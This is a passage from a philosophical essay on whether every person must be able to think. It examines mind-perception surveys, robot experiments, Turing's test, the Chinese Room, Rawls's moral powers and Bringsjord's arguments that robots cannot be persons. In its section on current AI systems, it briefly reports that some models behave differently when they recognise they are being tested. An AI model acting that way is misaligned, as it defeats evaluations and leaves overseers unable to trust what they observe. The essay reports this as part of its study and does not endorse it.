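Farah and Heberlein call this logically correct but silly. Suppose we are in a cinema in Philadelphia, we know that a projector is showing a film with Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt, and we have no evidence that either actor is in town. It would be silly to insist that they might be standing in front of the screen.

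The example works because a projector shows the same pictures wherever the actors are. The system that Farah and Heberlein describe seems more like a smoke alarm that also goes off when somebody burns toast. The alarm's mistakes don't show that there are no fires. Farah and Heberlein accept that our perception of size and motion is fairly accurate even though it also evolved, so the system can't be faulty just because it is innate. They also say that some things clearly have minds much like ours. They suggest that an oversensitive system helped our ancestors because missing a real agent was more harmful than imagining one, which assumes that there were real agents to miss.

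The philosopher Adina Roskies drew the more modest conclusion that persons are real but that we are prone to misjudge which beings are persons. Farah and Heberlein doubt that we can separate our considered views from our reactions to faces. They would rather drop the word "person" in ethics and ask how aware a being is and what interests it has. If everyone did this, the claim that a person must be able to think would fall out of use without anyone having shown it to be false.

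### Which beliefs the argument undercuts

Farah and Heberlein suggest that it may be so hard to deny that a vegetative patient or a fetus is a person because they have human faces. If they are right, some of the evidence against the thinking claim is weaker, because a philosopher who says that a child with anencephaly is a person, and concludes that some persons cannot think, is relying on the kind of judgement that a face can trigger. The effect is probably limited, since the child's parents would still call her a person when she was in another room, and Curtis and Vehmas kept their view of disabled people after much reflection.

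A debunker would need a different argument to attack the thinking claim itself. He might say that the features that make us see something as a person also make us attribute thoughts to it, so our failure to imagine a person who cannot think is no evidence that such a person is impossible. There is a little evidence for such a link. Greven, Downing and Ramsey (2016), in *Linking person perception and person knowledge in the human brain*, showed volunteers bodies together with statements about character. Activity in brain areas that respond to bodies then became more closely connected with activity in areas used to reason about minds.

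But we can resist these reactions. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that someone can treat a car as having a mind while understanding that real mental states might require a brain. The daughter at the hospital bed also resists when she sees her mother's face but accepts that her mother can no longer think. She still calls her mother a person, so our brains don't make it impossible to believe that someone who cannot think is a person.

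The argument also predicts the wrong pattern of intuitions. If reactions to faces and bodies controlled our considered judgements, the claim that every person has a body should seem at least as secure as the claim that every person can think. Yet many people who believe in God readily give up the claim about bodies, and hardly anybody thinks that whether the visitors from another planet are persons depends on what they look like.

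Debunking arguments face a further difficulty when their target may be a necessary truth. A debunker normally says that we would have held the belief even if it had been false, but if the thinking claim is necessary, it could not have been false. Our belief in it could still be unjustified. A student who answers sums by consulting her horoscope isn't justified in believing that seven and five make twelve, even though this is necessarily true, because the same method would give her wrong answers to other sums. The debunker therefore needs to show that whatever makes us accept the thinking claim also makes us accept false claims about persons. Our habit of seeing intentions in triangles is not quite an example, since nobody who has watched the film comes to believe that triangles have intentions.

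### How people compare minds

Psychologists and philosophers have also asked people directly about minds. In the most influential survey, *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analysed 2,399 completed online questionnaires about thirteen characters, including a frog, a five-month-old baby, a man in a vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each questionnaire covered one capacity, such as feeling hungry, telling right from wrong or thinking, and respondents compared the characters in pairs, judging which of the two was more capable of it.

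The answers about eighteen capacities varied along two main dimensions, which the researchers called Experience and Agency. The researchers measured how closely each capacity followed each dimension, with 1 as a perfect match. Hunger scored .97 for Experience and .15 for Agency, while self-control scored .18 and .97. Thought scored .68 and .73, so it belonged about equally to both. These respondents' answers about who could think seem to have followed their answers about who could feel almost as closely as their answers about who could plan.

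The sample was large but not representative, since people found the survey through links on psychology websites, and 78 per cent of them were white. The number of dimensions may also depend on the method. Kara Weisman and colleagues found three in their four studies and called them body, heart and mind (abstract reprinted in Bownds 2017). For the thinking claim, it matters more that Gray and colleagues never asked which of their characters were persons. We know how their respondents ranked the man in the vegetative state as a thinker, but not whether they would have called him a person.

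### Corporations and a robot called Jimmy

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people readily say that a group agent such as a corporation intends or believes something, but think it odd to say that it is feeling depressed. They concluded that we attribute conscious feelings to a thing based partly on its physical makeup, and other mental states based mainly on what it does.

If people mean literally that a corporation has beliefs, they seem to think that something can have thoughts without being a person in Locke's sense, which the thinking claim allows. If "the company believes" is only a manner of speaking, like "the printer hates me", their answers are not about thinking. We can't find out which they mean by asking whether a sentence sounds natural.

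In 2010, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked people about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Sytsma reports in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that people without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red but deny that he felt pain. Philosophers usually treat seeing red and feeling pain as the same type of state, because there is something it is like to be in each. The difference in people's answers suggests that this is not obvious to everyone.

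Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people said "saw" because they had no other way to report that the robot had registered a colour. They let participants choose as many statements as they liked from a list that included "Jimmy detected green", and only 7 out of 25 chose "Jimmy saw green". But only 16 out of 28 chose "saw green" for Timmy, a normal human being who had done the same task, so the list itself probably discouraged that answer. Sytsma repeated the experiment with 90 people, and 42 per cent said that Jimmy saw blue. When he changed "blue" to "the blue box" and asked 100 people, slightly more than half said that Jimmy saw it. Presumably nobody's theory of perception depends on that change in wording, so we should be careful about inferring a theory of mind from any one of these percentages.

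### Robots that pass for human

In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) described a company that makes robot babies out of silicon and steel. Nobody who looked after one for a day could tell it from a human baby. Participants read that a bee had stung both Jane, a human baby, and Jane-R, her robot double, and rated on a six-point scale whether each felt pain. They also answered questions about itches, warmth and pressure, and about a koala, a praying mantis and a Venus flytrap, each with a robot double.

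In the first study, the 81 participants who passed the comprehension questions were much more willing to attribute sensations to the living things than to the robots. This held even when comparing the Venus flytrap with the robot baby. In a second study, with 170 participants, the researchers added a short test of whether people think past an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Those who passed it were, if anything, less willing to say that the robots felt something, so the result doesn't look like a careless first reaction. McLaughlin and Rose agree with their participants about the robots but see no reason to think that a Venus flytrap feels anything, so they don't treat popular opinion as decisive.

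*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on robots described as almost or entirely like human beings. In one, 301 people saw the same photograph of a female pharmacy employee, but some of them read that it showed an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, the woman scored 8.60 for having consciousness and a soul, and the supposed robot 1.68. In another, with 201 people, the researchers added empathy and the ability to experience meaning, and the scores were 7.01 and 1.72. People who were less inclined to see the robot as a living organism also gave it lower scores for these qualities.

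The researchers call this a prejudice, because the robots were supposed to be indistinguishable from human beings. But in the second of these experiments, they explained that this meant the robots would look, move, talk and work just as humans do. A participant could accept all of that and still doubt, as McLaughlin and Rose do, that such a robot was conscious. She might be wrong, but her doubt would be a philosophical view and not necessarily a prejudice.

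Their last experiment comes closest to measuring thought. They told 519 people about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, and asked whether such a robot could understand when it was being harmed, grasp what damage to its body meant, and contemplate its own existence. The average score was 47 out of 100. It fell to 40 among participants who also read that the robots worked in radioactive mines and died there. The researchers think that people deny such robots a mind to avoid feeling guilty about using them. This is plausible, and if so, our judgements about robots are influenced by a motive unrelated to their abilities. However, participants may have assumed that engineers would not give much understanding to a machine meant for a mine. Moral concern fell further, from 51 to 35, so the lower opinion of the robots' minds probably explains only part of that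 fall.

In 2021, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter published a survey on legal personhood in which 1,061 American adults had to suppose that there was artificial intelligence able to feel pleasure and pain. About a third would give it legal personhood in at least some cases, fewer than for any of the eight other groups in the survey, which included corporations, animals and people who do not exist yet. These answers suggest that most people don't think the ability to feel is enough for legal personhood, but they show very little about who is a person in Locke's sense.

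| Whom or what people judged | Thinking | Feeling, consciousness or a soul |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen characters, from a frog to God | One capacity of eighteen | Several capacities, and a separate question about souls |
| Corporations | Believing and intending | Emotions and other feelings |
| Jimmy the robot | No, though seeing comes fairly close | Pain |
| A robot baby and other robot doubles | No | Pain, itches, warmth and pressure |
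| Humanlike robots working in shops | No | Consciousness and a soul, and in one study empathy and meaning |
| Humanlike robots working in mines | Understanding harm and contemplating one's existence | No |
| Artificial intelligence that can feel | No | Assumed in the question, which was about law |

### What a survey could settle

None of these researchers asked whether there could be a person who cannot think. A future study could describe a patient and ask participants whether she is a person and whether she can think. The researchers could then see whether participants who said that she is a person but cannot think withdrew either answer when they noticed the combination. They should ask separately whether the patient is a human being and whether she has a person's rights, because many people would otherwise use "person" to mean one of these things.

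The results would matter to a defender who claims to be describing the concept people already have. If most people still accepted the combination after sorting out these other meanings, she would have good reason to think her description was wrong. If most people rejected it, she would have evidence that they share her concept, but this would not show that the claim is a necessary truth, just as wide agreement with Euclid did not show that he was right about actual space.

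A survey can also show how easily people change their minds. In another of their experiments, De Freitas and colleagues had 200 people watch a video in which a professor argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and then write about why he was probably right. Belief that robots could eventually have such minds averaged 6.36 out of 10 in the first group and 3.02 in the second. Perhaps a short lecture could similarly shift people's confidence that persons must be able to think. But people can abandon a belief without good reason. To find out whether the lecture gave them one, we would have to examine the professor's argument rather than the ratings.

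## What kind of thinking a person needs

When someone says that a patient can or cannot think, "think" can mean anything from feeling cold to working out what is fair. This affects how strong the thinking claim is. Suppose that whatever can think in a narrow sense, N, can also think in a broad sense, B. If every person can think in the narrow sense, it follows that every person can think in the broad one:

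> □ ∀x (Px → Nx) and □ ∀x (Nx → Bx) together entail □ ∀x (Px → Bx)

If a person must be able to think in a narrow sense, then a person must also be able to think in any broader sense that includes it, but the reverse does not follow. A narrower sense of "think" therefore makes the claim stronger and opens it to more counterexamples.

### From feeling cold to being fair

René Descartes used the word "thought" very broadly. Hennig, in *A Problem with Descartes' Definition of Thought*, translates Descartes' definition as all that happens in us "such that we are conscious of it". Breathing is not thought in this sense, because we can breathe without being conscious of it. Descartes says that a thinking thing doubts, understands, wills, imagines and has sensory perceptions.

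In Descartes' sense of the word, a creature that feels warmth and pain but has no opinions can think, so requiring a person to be able to think does not exclude it. Nor does it exclude a disabled woman who has never formed a concept but enjoys her sister's company. If everyone used "think" this way, much of the dispute about disabled human beings would disappear. The child with anencephaly would remain a problem, because she apparently never becomes conscious of anything.

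Other senses of "think" require more than feeling. If a girl knows that the biscuits are in one of two tins and finds the red one empty, she can reason that they are in the blue one. She thinks about herself when she wonders whether she will get into trouble for eating them. If she leaves half for her brother because that is fair, not just because he would tell on her, she is also responding to a moral norm. Each of these abilities seems to depend on the one before. Descartes's sense doesn't fit neatly into this series, since it requires consciousness but no reasoning. A machine might be able to calculate without being conscious.

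| To think is to... | Who can do it | Who or what cannot |
|---|---|---|
| be conscious of something, even a feeling | A newborn who feels cold | A child with anencephaly |
| calculate | A pupil doing sums, and perhaps a pocket calculator | A newborn |
| reason with propositions | The girl looking for biscuits | A pocket calculator |
| think of oneself as oneself | The girl who expects trouble | A dog that just wants to go out |
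| act on a moral norm because it is right | The girl who shares out of fairness | A toddler |

### The pocket calculator

Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, calls his calculator Cal and gives a short argument about it:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people would accept both premises until they saw the conclusion. They might then say that Cal doesn't really calculate, because Cal isn't conscious. Hauser replies that we can't observe anyone else's consciousness either, so if consciousness were our test for thinking, we ought to doubt that our friends think. This reply is weaker than it looks, because consciousness could be part of what thinking is without being the sign we use to recognise it. A doctor may recognise measles by the rash, but the disease is an infection, and someone with a painted rash doesn't have it.

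The philosopher Fred Dretske raised a different objection, that a computer's symbols have no causal connection with the things they stand for, whereas real dogs helped give us the word "dog". Hauser answers that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, surely meant something by the words in her books, though she had never seen or heard most of what they described. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, since nobody can see a number or be affected by one.

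Hauser takes more seriously the objection that thinking requires many connected abilities and Cal has only one. But a laptop could add numbers by exactly the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that the laptop was calculating and Cal was not, just because the laptop could also do other things.

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005), Hauser claims only that Cal, his pocket calculator, has at least one kind of mental state, not that it is conscious or has a self. In comments published with the essay, William Rapaport accepts that claim but denies that Cal thinks in the fuller sense of having all or most mental abilities.

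In Hauser's sense of "think", the thinking claim means only that every person has at least one mental ability. This follows almost immediately from the definition of a metaphysical person as a being of a certain mental kind, so it is very hard to see what could refute it. But the claim then helps very little in deciding which beings are persons. It states only a necessary condition, so it does not imply that Cal is a person. It also can't settle any dispute about a being with even one mental ability, and most disputes about persons concern such beings.

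### Turing's test and Block's machine

Functional thinking is defined by what it does, and thinking is conscious if there is something it is like to do it. Locke thought that consciousness accompanies all thinking, so he had no reason to ask which kind a person needs. Machines make it easier to imagine one kind without the other.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that Turing meant success to show intelligence, but accepted that an intelligent machine might fail because it was bad at imitating humans. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.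 Machines in a competition that year fooled nobody. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators in five-minute conversations chose the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had been told to adopt a humanlike persona.

If passing Turing's test is enough for thinking, a being that reasons without any experience can think, provided it can also hold a conversation. Turing expected the objection that such a being might not be conscious. He answered, much as Hauser did later, that by this standard we could never be sure anyone but ourselves was thinking.

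In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test without working anything out. Suppose the test lasts an hour. Block's programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in that time. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. No real machine could store so many conversations, but Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle. He thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its answers would belong to the programmers.

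Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a thing produces its answers, as well as on the answers themselves. This is a good objection to treating conversation as enough for thinking, but it does not show that thinking must be conscious. Something that reached its answers by inference would be quite unlike Block's machine, even if it felt nothing. The machine also somewhat supports the claim that every person can think, at least in the functional sense, since most of us would not call it a person, any more than we would the neighbour whose receiver turned static into sensible remarks.

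### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined sitting in a room with a rule book in English while people outside passed him sheets of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes other shapes back. The people outside think a fluent speaker is answering them, though Searle understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it too would have only rules for handling shapes.

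According to the best-known reply, Searle is just one part of a system, and the whole system, including the rule book and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would still not understand a word. His critics can say that this assumes what he needs to prove, since there might be understanding in his head that is not his.

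Others suggested putting the program in a robot, so that a camera and arms would connect its symbols with the world. Searle thought the camera would only supply more symbols. A third group proposed a program that simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that a man could run the same simulation by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

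*Searle's Chinese Box* (Hauser 1997) calls Searle's argument "logically and scientifically a dud". Hauser's essay on the calculator objects more specifically to Searle's claim that a computer's symbols mean something to us but nothing to the computer. Hauser thinks this comes very close to saying that there is nothing it is like for the computer to use them. Searle could reply that the man in the room is conscious throughout and still doesn't understand, so something other than consciousness must be missing, but he would then have to say what it is. If it is the experience of understanding, his argument assumes that thinking must be conscious.

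Searle later held that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. On that view, a being that could never have experiences has no thoughts, however well it seems to reason. He never denied that a machine of some other design might think, and he regarded the brain as a machine that does.

### Rawls's two moral powers

The political philosopher John Rawls looked for principles of justice that citizens could share while disagreeing about religion and philosophy. In *Political Liberalism*, he therefore defined citizens, as free and equal persons, by two capacities he called moral powers, without relying on any theory of the mind. The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. Someone without it would not see why other people's claims mattered. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of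 one's own good, without which a person would have no aims to advance by cooperating.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI system with no experience of any kind could have both powers, and would then be a person in Rawls's sense. Understanding a principle and applying it to a case are abilities we can test, and Rawls never says that they must come with feelings.

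It is less obvious that such a system could act *from* a principle instead of merely conforming to it, as a shopkeeper does if he gives the right change only when a policeman is watching. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say Rawls needs this distinction because he wants a stable society, and people who comply only when it suits them will stop when the balance of power changes. On their reading, he needs citizens whose commitment to justice would survive such changes. They think engineers could give a machine such a commitment without giving it feelings. We could test for it by checking whether the machine applied the same principles in the minority as in the majority.

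This seems to put too much weight on reliability. They suggest, for example, that a machine could have a monitor that blocks any action that would break the rules. But a locked till doesn't make a cashier honest, however reliably it keeps her from stealing. Their suggestion that researchers could look inside the machine is more promising, because this might show that the principles were producing its decisions. A critic could still doubt that such a cause is a reason for the machine, but she would have to explain the difference without simply appealing to experience.

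Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a machine could have a conception of the good, such as making discoveries or helping people. The second moral power might seem to need feelings more than the first, because it concerns what makes one's own life go well. But they describe an artist who cares about her work and not at all about being happy. A liberal state can't tell her that she has no real conception of the good.

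One could object that nothing is good *for* a machine that feels nothing, just as it isn't good for a spreadsheet to show a profit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that many theories of welfare count achievements or satisfied desires as good for someone even if she feels nothing. They add that for Rawls, citizens have claims on one another because they choose and revise their own aims, and feeling strongly about a claim doesn't give it extra weight. These replies interpret Rawls well. The artist is a less helpful example because she can still be miserable, which may be part of why we care whether she gets a studio.

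They also consider the objection that a machine's aims are not its own because it got them from training. They answer that upbringing does much the same to us, and that we count as autonomous because we can revise what we were taught.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against adding sentience to Rawls's definition of a person because, even if everyone accepted the requirement, people would disagree about which machines were sentient. The definition would then depend on the sort of dispute that Rawls wanted to avoid. They would rather accept artificial persons and rethink what human beings and machines would owe one another, since the two would differ too much to have identical rights.

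A person of this sort would reason, plan and consider what is fair. It would therefore fit the claim that every person is capable of functional thinking, but it would be a counterexample to the claim that every person is capable of conscious thinking. However, Rawls wrote his definition to specify who counts as an equal citizen, and he left open what persons are. Even if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right about the definition, they haven't shown that a metaphysical person could lack experience.

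### Persons and experience

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, assumes nearly the opposite. He holds that an AI without any conscious experience would fall far short of being a person, and that one with the full human range of experience would be a person. By "person" he means a being that deserves the same moral consideration as a human. He offers these claims as assumptions he hopes readers will find plausible, so they aren't an independent argument against Howells-Whitaker and Lazar.

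Utilitarians have an obvious reason to agree with him, because they think pleasure and suffering are what matter. Philosophers who care more about rational thought usually say that the right kind of potential for it is enough, since they want to include infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Someone who thinks a person needs conscious thinking can make the same allowance, as long as "potential" does not include whatever engineers could turn a computer into.

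Locke would have required a person to be conscious. But the idea of a person who thinks without feeling is older than computers. The encyclopedia suggests that orthodox Christians may have understood the thoughts of God and the angels this way. An angel without sensations could presumably still be aware of its thoughts, however, whereas the machine that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine is not aware of anything.

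If persons must be capable of conscious thinking, it may be impossible to tell whether some machines are persons. Schwitzgebel calls an AI a *debatable person* if it is reasonable to think that it might be a person and also reasonable to think that it might fall far short. Whether a machine is a debatable person depends on our evidence, so a community that knew more might have no doubt about the same machine. If we gave debatable persons full rights, we might sacrifice human beings' real interests for things that have no interests, and if we refused, we might do terrible wrongs to our equals.

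McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, explains why better evidence may not arrive soon. He imagines a machine that works on the same principles as current AI and has every feature we would take as strong evidence of consciousness in an animal. It might, for instance, have a *global workspace*, which makes information available to many processes at once. According to one leading theory, information in the brain becomes conscious when it is made available in this way. But scientists have tested the theory only on living things, so we can't infer from the results whether a workspace is enough by itself or produces consciousness only in an organism. To decide, we would need to know why a workspace should produce any experience at all, and no theory explains this. McClelland concludes that we should not claim either that the machine is conscious or that it isn't.

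McClelland is more willing to draw cautious conclusions about animals, which may be inconsistent. An octopus is alive, as we are, but its brain is very different from ours. Without the explanation he says we lack, it is hard to be sure that being alive is the similarity that matters.

McClelland's agnosticism also makes it harder to refute the claim that every person is capable of conscious thinking. To refute it with a real machine, we would need to know that the machine was a person and that it had no experience. If McClelland is right, we could not know that the most impressive machines had no experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar avoid this difficulty by stipulating that their machine feels nothing, which is fair in a thought experiment. But we then have to rely on our judgement that the imagined machine would be a person, and a philosopher who thinks that persons must be conscious will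 not share that judgement.

### What current systems can do

Some AI systems now seem to reason with propositions in the functional sense. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, which found serious flaws in widely used software and worked out how to exploit them, almost always without human help after the first instruction. It could not have read the answers off a list like Block's, since nobody had written them down. Evidence for the more demanding senses is weaker. Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which suggests that they represent something about their own situation. On moral questions, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite work by Kilov and colleagues, in which the models' reasoning matched or exceeded human standards only when the important features of a case were obvious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that no current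 system has Rawls's two powers, which a person must be able to exercise over a whole life. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, also judge that current language models fail the leading criteria for being natural persons in law, which usually include sentience and the capacity for self-governance.

These abilities don't show whether the systems have any experience. McClelland thinks that doubts about current AI are well founded, and is agnostic only about more advanced machines. But experts disagree even about current systems. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI was already conscious, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth and others think that conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. The systems' own statements are little help, because the systems learn to write from text written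 by conscious humans. In 2020, a group of philosophers gave the language model GPT-3 their essays about it. It wrote that it was not conscious and could not feel pain, but also that it was replying only to defend its honour.

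## Arguments that robots cannot be persons

What GPT-3 wrote about itself gives us little reason to think that it is a person or that it isn't. Philosophers who are sure that no machine could be a person rely on general arguments instead, and most of these have the same form:

1. Every person has feature F.
2. No robot can have F.
3. So no robot can be a person.

One argument that robots cannot be persons has two premises. The *person premise* is that every person has some feature F, which might be free will, a soul or a living body. The *robot premise* is that no robot can have F. The argument is valid, so anyone who believes that a certain robot is a person must reject at least one premise. If everyone who meets a robot takes it for a person, we could conclude that it has F, that persons don't need F, or that everyone is mistaken.

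### Putting numbers on the premises

Let p be the probability of the person premise and r the probability that a particular robot lacks F. If the robot is a person, either some person lacks F or this robot has it. The chance that the robot is a person therefore cannot be higher than those two chances added together:

> P(the robot is a person) ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − r)

Suppose F is free will, p is 0.8 and r is 0.95. The limit is then 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so two fairly probable premises still allow up to a one in four chance that the robot is a person. If the premises are independent, the limit falls only slightly, to 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24. The actual chance could be lower, because a robot could have free will and still not be a person.

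| F | p | r | Highest chance that the robot is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Thinking | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Thinking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thinking | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Being human | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If F is thinking and we are certain that persons must be able to think, the limit is 1 − r. The argument then depends only on whether the robot can think, so it gives almost no help to someone who believes that the robot probably can. If F is being human, the argument depends only on whether persons must be human, since no robot is human.

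The inequality also shows how a convincing robot would change our other beliefs. Suppose a woman works with a robot for years and comes to think it 90 per cent likely to be a person. Her doubts about the two premises must then add up to at least 0.9. If she is certain that persons must be able to think, she has to be at least 90 per cent sure that the robot can. When F is being human, she can't become similarly sure that the robot is human, so she has to give up most of her confidence that persons are human.

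All of this concerns a single robot. To conclude that no robot could ever be a person, we would need the probability that no possible robot has F. That will usually be lower than the probability that one particular robot lacks F, because a single robot with F would refute the general claim.

### Bringsjord's two claims

John Pollock, who distinguished the two kinds of defeater, also wanted to build something that could reason with them. In *How to Build a Person* (1989), he imagined a machine called Oscar with sensors that detect damage to its body. He then imagined a later model with additional sensors that monitor the first ones, so it can notice false alarms. Pollock thought that a machine whose states were related in the same rational way as ours would be a person. He spent years on a program, also called OSCAR, that drew conclusions and withdrew them when it met a defeater.

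In *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1994), the American logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord sums up his 1992 book in two claims. He predicts that AI researchers will keep producing machines that pass harder and harder versions of Turing's test, but that the attempt to build a person, which he calls the "Person Building Project", will inevitably fail.

Bringsjord therefore expects convincing robots. *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, in an extract from the bookseller Ex Libris, imagines a time when the classroom question of how you know that the person next to you isn't a robot has become "deadly serious". A machine that talks like a person would confirm his first claim without affecting the second. His view is thus harder to refute than the view that robots will always be clumsy, but he has to find a feature that every person has and no conversation could reveal.

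In 1998 Bringsjord listed five propositions that he takes supporters of computational theories of mind to accept. Rapaport (1998), in *How minds can be computational systems*, quotes them. In plainer words, they are:

1. Whatever can be worked out by an explicit procedure, a Turing machine can work out. (A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape.)
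2. Persons are Turing machines.
3. Turing's test is valid.
4. Researchers will succeed in building persons.
5. They will succeed in building things that pass Turing's test.

Bringsjord accepts the claim about passing the test but denies that researchers will build persons, mainly because he thinks persons are not Turing machines. Rapaport accepts all five claims, though he would rather say that cognition is computable than that persons are Turing machines.

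The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "all thought is computation" and "some artificial computation is thought" are independent claims. People might think in a way that no computer copies, while computers think in another. Rapaport compares this to travelling between two places either on foot or by car. So to show that robots cannot be persons, Bringsjord has to show both that human beings differ from Turing machines and that every person must have whatever makes us different.

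### Free will

Bringsjord's argument about free will is easiest to follow in a later version, from a 2007 paper that Bishop (2023) describes in his review of an essay on cyborgs and the law. A robot is holding a ball that represents the Earth, and it can hold on or let go. We might call one action moral and the other immoral, but Bringsjord says that the robot's programmers made the decision. They could include a random element so that the robot sometimes surprised them, but then the random element would determine what the robot did, and it still wouldn't have chosen freely.

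The same reasoning seems to rule out free will in human beings. A nurse did not choose her genes or her upbringing, and if her actions depend partly on chance, she didn't choose that either. Someone who thinks she is free needs a third possibility, such as that she herself causes her decisions and no earlier event does. They then have to explain why a robot couldn't do the same. A philosopher who thinks free will is compatible with determinism may say that the nurse is free because she acts on her own reasons and would respond to better ones. But a robot might be able to do this too, which makes it harder to defend the premise that robots are not free.

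The person premise, that a person must have free will, is more doubtful. Some philosophers believe that nobody has free will, yet they seem to regard their relatives as persons. If we met a robot that seemed to be a person and then learned that it had no free will, we could still regard it as a person.

### Gödel and the busy beaver

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, as long as a machine could check its proofs. He also showed how to construct such a truth for each system. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this distinguishes us from machines, because for any machine proposed as a model of the mind, there is a sentence that the machine can't prove but that we can see is true.

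Putnam had already given the best-known answer to this type of argument. We can see that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, but the machine can prove that conditional too. To get further than the machine, we would have to know that the system is consistent, which would be very hard to know about a system complicated enough to describe all our mathematical thinking.

Bringsjord bases his case partly on Gödel's work, but he does not accept every argument from it. In 2000 he and Hong Xiao published a refutation of one by the physicist Roger Penrose. In 2006 he and several colleagues offered a different argument, based on a puzzle called the busy beaver. The puzzle is to find the largest number of marks that a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can print if it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. The answer is 4 for two states, 6 for three, and 13 for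 four. No single program gives the right answer for every number of states. Bringsjord and his colleagues suggested that once human beings have solved the puzzle for one number of states, they can eventually solve it for the next, so they can in principle do something that no computer can.

They called this argument formidable but not conclusive. Its weak point is the step from one number of states to the next. A large online collaboration settled the case of five states only in 2024, with extensive help from computers, and some machines with six states pose problems nobody knows how to solve.

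It is also hard to see how this supports a person premise. Few people have worked out a Gödel sentence, and a man who gave up mathematics at fourteen is still a person. The busy beaver argument seems to concern what human beings could do together over centuries, which isn't a feature of any one of them. A defender could say that each of us has the relevant capacity because of the kind of thing we are. But he would then need to explain why a robot that can't do the mathematics lacks this capacity when a person who can't do it has it.

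### Being wrong about how things seem

Bringsjord's argument from introspection begins with a much more ordinary ability. You can be wrong about whether there is a ghost on the stairs, but he thinks that you cannot be wrong about whether you *seem* to see one. He calls the general thesis "hyper-weak incorrigibilism". For pain, it says of any person s:

> □ (s believes that s seems to be in pain → s seems to be in pain)

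He applies this to robots whose beliefs are sentences stored in a knowledge base. If such a robot is like a person in this respect, "I seem to be in pain" can be in its knowledge base only when it seems to the robot that it is in pain. But a hardware fault could put the sentence there when nothing seemed painful to the robot. The robot could then make a mistake that no person can make, so it isn't a person.

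Rapaport first suggests that for a robot to seem to itself to be in pain is just for it to believe that it is in pain. Bringsjord objected that how things seem to someone can differ from what they believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines still seem unequal to someone who knows that they are the same length. Rapaport agrees about the lines but not about states like pain. On his reading, the thesis is only that if a robot believes that it believes it is in pain, then it does believe that it is in pain. A simple robot might store both beliefs as the same sentence, and then the thesis would be trivially true of it.

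Rapaport also describes Cassie, a program he built with colleagues, which can store beliefs about its own beliefs separately. They could give Cassie a built-in rule that whenever it believes that it believes it is in pain, it believes it is in pain. Suppose Cassie believes it is not in pain, but a fault makes it believe that it believes it is in pain. The rule would then produce a contradiction, which Cassie's system for revising beliefs would detect, and Cassie would have to give up one of the conflicting beliefs. Rapaport says the thesis would be true of Cassie whichever belief it gave up.

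This doesn't quite answer Bringsjord. A fault could also damage the rule or the system that detects contradictions, and his thesis is that such mistakes are impossible, so it isn't enough that Cassie would correct them. Rapaport's better reply is that brains can fail too. If a fault could make a computer wrong about how things seem to it, perhaps a small stroke could do the same to a human being. The patient would still be a person, so the person premise would be false.

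Bringsjord could avoid this reply if our knowledge of how things seem to us didn't depend on anything physical. In a Mind Matters podcast (2024), he accepts the conclusion that we are not physical. In another Mind Matters podcast (2025), he says he has long thought that the objects studied in logic and mathematics are non-physical, and that this implies something deep about us. The step from those objects to us needs a good deal of support, since we can think about things without being made of the same material, as a geologist does with granite. It also changes the subject of the argument about robots. If we are partly non-physical, we would need to know why a robot couldn't be too, and a story about faulty hardware doesn't explain that.

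### Agnostics and other reviewers

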